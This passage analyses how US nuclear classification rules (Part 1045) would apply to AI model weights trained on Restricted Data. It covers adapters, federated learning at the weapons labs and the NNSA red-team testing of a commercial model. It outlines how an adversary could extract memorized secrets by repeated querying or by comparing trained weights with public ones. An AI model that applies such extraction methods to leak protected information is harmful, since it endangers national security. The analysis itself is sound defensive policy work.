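| Answers | Results | Results |

Prompts and retrieved documents correspond closely to the input deck. They describe the problem at hand, the user can change them for the next question, and deleting them leaves the model unchanged. The Decoder distinguishes models that read classified data from models that learn from it, which matches the distinction between a deck and a fitted constant.

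For some models, the match between weights and a material table is nearly exact. *Assessment of Data-Management Infrastructure Needs for Production Use of Advanced Machine Learning* (Allan, Oldfield and colleagues, 2023) examines nine projects at the three weapons laboratories. One of them, at Sandia, uses machine learning to model materials in solid mechanics. Such a model takes a material's deformation and returns a stress, which the solver would otherwise get from a formula or a table. Part 1045 presumes that material properties are Restricted Data if they apply under conditions reached in nuclear explosions and are principally useful only for weapons. Ordinary solid mechanics involves far less extreme conditions. But if a laboratory fitted a network to properties that met both criteria, it could hardly argue that storing them as weights instead of table rows made them unclassified.

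The mapping is looser for language models. The drag constant represents friction, but a single weight in a language model usually doesn't represent anything a physicist could name. Weights can also store text, whereas a material table holds only material properties. They could even contain an entire input deck if it appeared often enough in training. The rival mapping is therefore a good description of what weights do, but it doesn't limit what they can contain.

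### Five cases

Under Part 1045, a file is classified if it "contains or reveals" classified information, regardless of which part of a weapons code it resembles. The table applies that test to five kinds of model, and the results are unofficial predictions.

| Model | Architecture | Data | Weights | Confidence | Missing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights that read Restricted Data by retrieval | Unclassified | Classified, including the search database | Unclassified | High | Whether staff may say which open models are useful for weapon design |
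| Open weights with a separate adapter trained on Restricted Data | Unclassified | Classified | Original weights unclassified, adapter probably classified | High for the original weights, medium for the adapter | How to test what an adapter reveals |
| Full weights trained further on Restricted Data | Unclassified | Classified | Probably classified as a whole | Medium | How to choose the level, and how to declassify the file later |
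| Model trained only on public physics and ENDF | Unclassified | Unclassified | Probably unclassified | Medium | When a model's own inferences count as Restricted Data |
| Unpublished architecture with no classified content | Unclassified, perhaps a trade secret | Unclassified | Unclassified | High | None, unless the design reveals weapons work |

For open weights with retrieval, the remaining doubt is what staff may say about the model. The department's old public list classified the fact that an unclassified code is useful for weapon design. Yet Carlson's slides name Meta's Llama 3 family and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano as the open models behind the laboratories' federated project, and Sandia National Laboratories says the project serves nuclear deterrence. Officials evidently saw no problem with publishing both facts. They may not apply the old topic to general-purpose language models, or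 they may think "nuclear deterrence" is too broad to reveal anything about design.

An adapter is meaningless without the weights it modifies, so a laboratory could call it harmless only if those weights were secret. Here anyone can download them, so a person who obtains the adapter has the whole trained model. A classifier should therefore judge the adapter by what it and the other weights reveal together. It is fairly certain that the laboratory would have to protect both the adapter and the fully trained weights while the Director considered them. The Director's decision is less certain, so the table gives only medium confidence.

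The model trained on public physics raises the hardest legal question, because it might combine training documents that are each unclassified into a statement that is classified by association. If a laboratory builds the model, staff have to submit it for review, as they would a document drawn from the open literature. If a company builds it, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify the result. ENDF is somewhat reassuring, since it is a large, carefully selected and nearly complete collection of nuclear data that the government still treats as unclassified.

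Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration was testing a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for this problem, and that Anthropic did not disclose the findings. The lack of disclosure doesn't mean the testers found anything, because even saying that the model's answers were wrong could reveal a secret.

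The Atomic Energy Act does not protect an unpublished architecture with no classified content, although its owner may have good reasons to keep it secret. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) cover the techniques and know-how behind AI systems in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their scheme lets a developer protect weights and techniques at different levels, such as strong protection for the weights and only basic protection for the techniques.

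But the two are not fully separable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. For instance, anyone who opens a file with 80 layers of 8,192 by 8,192 matrices can see the number and size of the layers. A developer who publishes the weights therefore also publishes much of the architecture. Similarly, the deck for a weapons code can reveal some of the code's methods when its options describe the solver.

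### Why nobody can mark weights portion by portion

A reviewer who finds a secret dimension on line 12 of a deck can mark or delete that line. A secret in a model's weights usually can't be isolated this way. Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b. It answers one question with a + b, which should be 42 and is secret, and another with a − b, which should be 8 and is public. Training finds a = 25 and b = 17. Both answers depend on both weights, so deleting either weight to remove the secret would also change the public answer.

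Both answers depend on both weights, so neither weight holds only the secret or only the public fact. Setting b to zero changes both answers to 25. To remove the secret and keep the public answer, somebody has to change both weights, for instance to 24 and 16, which give 40 and 8. With billions of weights and millions of facts, the same overlap makes it very difficult to change one answer without changing others. It is also hard to check that the old answer is gone.

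The rules still work for files that nobody can mark in portions, because portion marking is optional for Restricted Data. Declassification is harder. Sinkula warns that word processors keep deleted text, so a file stays classified after its secrets are deleted, until a program approved by the Department of Energy has scrubbed it. Training a model to refuse certain questions is rather like deleting text in a word processor, because the answer no longer appears on the screen but the information may still be in the file.

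A laboratory can't reliably redact classified information from a model's weights, but it can keep a copy of the weights from before the classified training. Going back to that copy removes the secret, along with everything else the model has learned since.

### What it would mean for weights to reveal a secret

People who review documents for classification rarely need a precise definition of "reveals", because a knowledgeable reader either can or can't work out the secret from the text. Models require a more precise definition because a model gives different answers on different attempts, and some of them are right by chance.

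Suppose the secret is the shock position of 0.83, and a model that was not trained on it would output each of the 100 values from 0.01 to 1.00 equally often, so 0.83 would come up one time in 100. After training on the laboratory's reports, the model outputs 0.83 one time in 20 and spreads its other answers evenly. A single answer reveals very little, since it is wrong 95 percent of the time, but a person who asks 1,000 times gets 0.83 about 50 times and each of the other values about 10 times, which makes the secret obvious. Whether the model's weights reveal the number therefore depends on how many times the reviewer assumes an adversary will ask.

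Whether a model reveals something also depends on what else the adversary has. Someone with only a chat window can count how often each answer appears, while someone with the model file can calculate the probability of every possible answer directly, or compare the trained weights with the public weights they started from. An expert would know what to ask and could rule out impossible answers. Part 1045 doesn't specify a number of questions, level of skill or probability at which a model starts to reveal something. European data protection regulators at least have a threshold, which is an insignificant likelihood of extraction.

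A standard for nuclear secrets would have to be stricter than that. Many facts about weapons stay sensitive for decades, methods of extraction will probably improve in that time, and a laboratory can't recall weights once it has published them. A sensible test would therefore give the reviewer the weights, the public starting point and expert help, and would compare the results with those from a model trained without the classified documents. If both models did equally well on questions about the classified material, the test would have detected no leak, though methods invented later might still find one.

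Weights can also reveal too much to people who have a clearance. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports that Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, was less worried about leaks to the public than about a single model serving a whole department whose staff are not all allowed to see the same secrets. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) proposes training one model to answer according to the user's role. This could control what each person sees, but because all the answers come from the same weights, whoever classifies the weights would still have to do so at the level required for the most sensitive role.

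A blog post hosted by Canisius University in New York State takes the strictest view of a single disclosure. It describes a hypothetical setup in which a Top Secret model checks a Secret model's answers. If the checker found Top Secret information in an answer, the post argues, the Secret model would itself become Top Secret and have to go offline for sanitization. This is a reasonable precaution, but one answer is weak evidence that the weights contain the information. It could have come from the prompt or a retrieved document, or the model could have guessed it. The reviewer should first repeat the question without the documents.

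### Three ways to mark a trained model

The simplest policy is to mark the whole file at the classification level of its training data. *Securing Sensitive AI*, a marketing page from the contractor Everforth ECS, states as settled fact that models trained on sensitive data "inherit the same classification". Part 1045 has no such inheritance rule, but the policy is easy to follow and doesn't require testing what the weights reveal. It also resembles the treatment of Wen Ho Lee's archives, where one Secret file out of twelve made the whole archive Secret.

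Marking the whole file as classified restricts a great deal of harmless material. Carlson puts a 70-billion-weight model at about 130 gigabytes, roughly 200 times the size of the text in Sandia's first in-house dataset. The original weights stay public, but the laboratory could not share anything else the model learned in the extra training, such as better mathematics. Only cleared staff on classified computers could use the new version.

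Marking the whole file at the level of its training data is a convenient starting point, but it can also set the level too high or too low. A model trained once on a single Secret memo, among billions of other words, may have retained nothing from it. Marking that model Secret would be overclassification, which Sinkula counts as misclassification just like marking too low. A model trained on thousands of Confidential reports might need a higher level than any of them, because a compilation can be more sensitive than its parts.

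A laboratory can limit the damage from a wrong marking by confining the classified training to a detachable adapter. This is the closest equivalent of the classified addendum that Part 1045 recommends. *AdapterSwap* (2024) tests the idea on public web pages, treating each website as a separate access category with its own adapter. The measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is choosing, so lower is better:

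| Original model | With the right adapter | With the best of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 4.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemma | 3.1 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2 | 2.4 | 15.2 |
| Mistral | 1.9 | 28.2 |

The adapters hold most of what the models learned about each website, and removing one removes that knowledge, which helps with separation. But a perplexity of 1.9 means the Mistral model could predict many tokens almost exactly, so the adapter may well have memorized some of the text. Part of the gap must come from the comparison, because an adapter trained on the wrong website could make the predictions worse than no adapter.

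*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) adds access control to this arrangement. An organization trains one adapter for each level of access, such as one that reveals sensitive details and one that masks them. Each request includes a special token as a key, which a small network uses to activate a single adapter. The key controls access through the chat window but does not protect the adapter files. Someone who copied the revealing adapter could load it without the key, so a laboratory would still have to keep that adapter on a classified computer.

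*DOMBA* (2024) reports that training a separate model for each access level can substantially reduce quality, because each level has too little data. *DOMBA* instead divides the documents into two groups, trains a model on each and combines their predictions, so that a token gets a high probability only if, roughly, both models give it a high probability. If one model gives 0.83 a probability of 60 percent and the other gives it 1 percent, the combined model will rarely output 0.83. This would not block a weapons fact that appears in both groups, and the two models still have to be stored securely.

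The main objection to adapters is that the file is smaller but still unreadable. A classifier has no better way to tell what is in 84 megabytes of weights than in 130 gigabytes. Combining two adapters could also produce a classified association that neither would produce alone. Even so, using an adapter is probably the best of the three policies when it works well enough, because a cautious marking then restricts only the small file and leaves the large one public.

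The remaining possibility is a handling rule like PARD, under which staff would protect new weights in a standard way until somebody reviewed them. The nearest current equivalent is the rule for working papers in Part 1045. Staff must mark an unreviewed file as a working paper and protect it at the highest level it might contain, which is much stricter than PARD was. A classifier has to review the file when it leaves the group developing it, when staff file it permanently, or 180 days after its last change.

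That deadline suits reports better than models. A model in continuous training changes every few seconds, so its 180 days would never run out, and the laboratory could use it for years as a working paper without anyone deciding what it contained. The PARD backlog grew similarly, although its reviewers could at least read the files. A looser version would be less of a burden day to day, but it would give the weakest protection to the files that people understand least. A temporary rule is therefore useful only if a review method already exists or the laboratory sets a firm date for producing one.

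### Exchanging weight updates instead of documents

Sandia Lab News describes the federated project as training a shared model "without explicitly exchanging the datasets themselves". The documents stay separate, so a physicist at Livermore can't open a Sandia report, search it or see who wrote it. Whether the information in them also stays separate depends on how much of it someone could recover from the model's weights.

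Averaging partly hides each laboratory's change from the others. In the earlier example of a single weight, Livermore can work out from the average that the three laboratories' changes add up to 0.015. By subtracting its own change of 0.006, it learns that the other two add up to 0.009, but not that Sandia's was 0.012. With only two laboratories, each could work out the other's change exactly.

The computer that averages the changes receives each one separately. Carlson describes two arrangements for the averaging. In federated averaging, a central server does it. In swarm learning, the laboratories communicate directly and a randomly chosen one does it, so over many rounds each laboratory would see the others' individual changes. The project uses the central server for its larger models, for reasons of computer memory, not secrecy.

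Sending the changes at lower precision wouldn't guarantee secrecy either. Even at one bit per weight, an update to a model with 8 billion weights would take up a gigabyte, more than the text in Sandia's first dataset.

The Keystone Principle forbids dividing classified information into parts that are all unclassified. Carlson's tests on public papers took eight rounds, each of which produced an update to the model's weights. If the laboratories repeated the tests with Restricted Data, they might find that no single update revealed anything, because each one changed the weights only slightly. But anyone who collected all eight updates could add them up and get the trained model. If that model revealed a secret, at least one of the updates would have to be classified.

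The principle does not rule out federated learning. If the laboratories classify the updates and send them over a classified network, they are moving classified information from one protected place to another, as they do every day. Federated learning gives them control over who can read whose documents. Part 1045 may treat the three laboratories as a single "originating activity", since its definition of that term includes working groups. If so, they could exchange the weights as working papers before a final review.

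An update would be unclassified on its own merits only if it were nearly the same whether or not the training data contained the secret. Differential privacy can guarantee this for a single record, but not for a fact that appears throughout a laboratory's archive.
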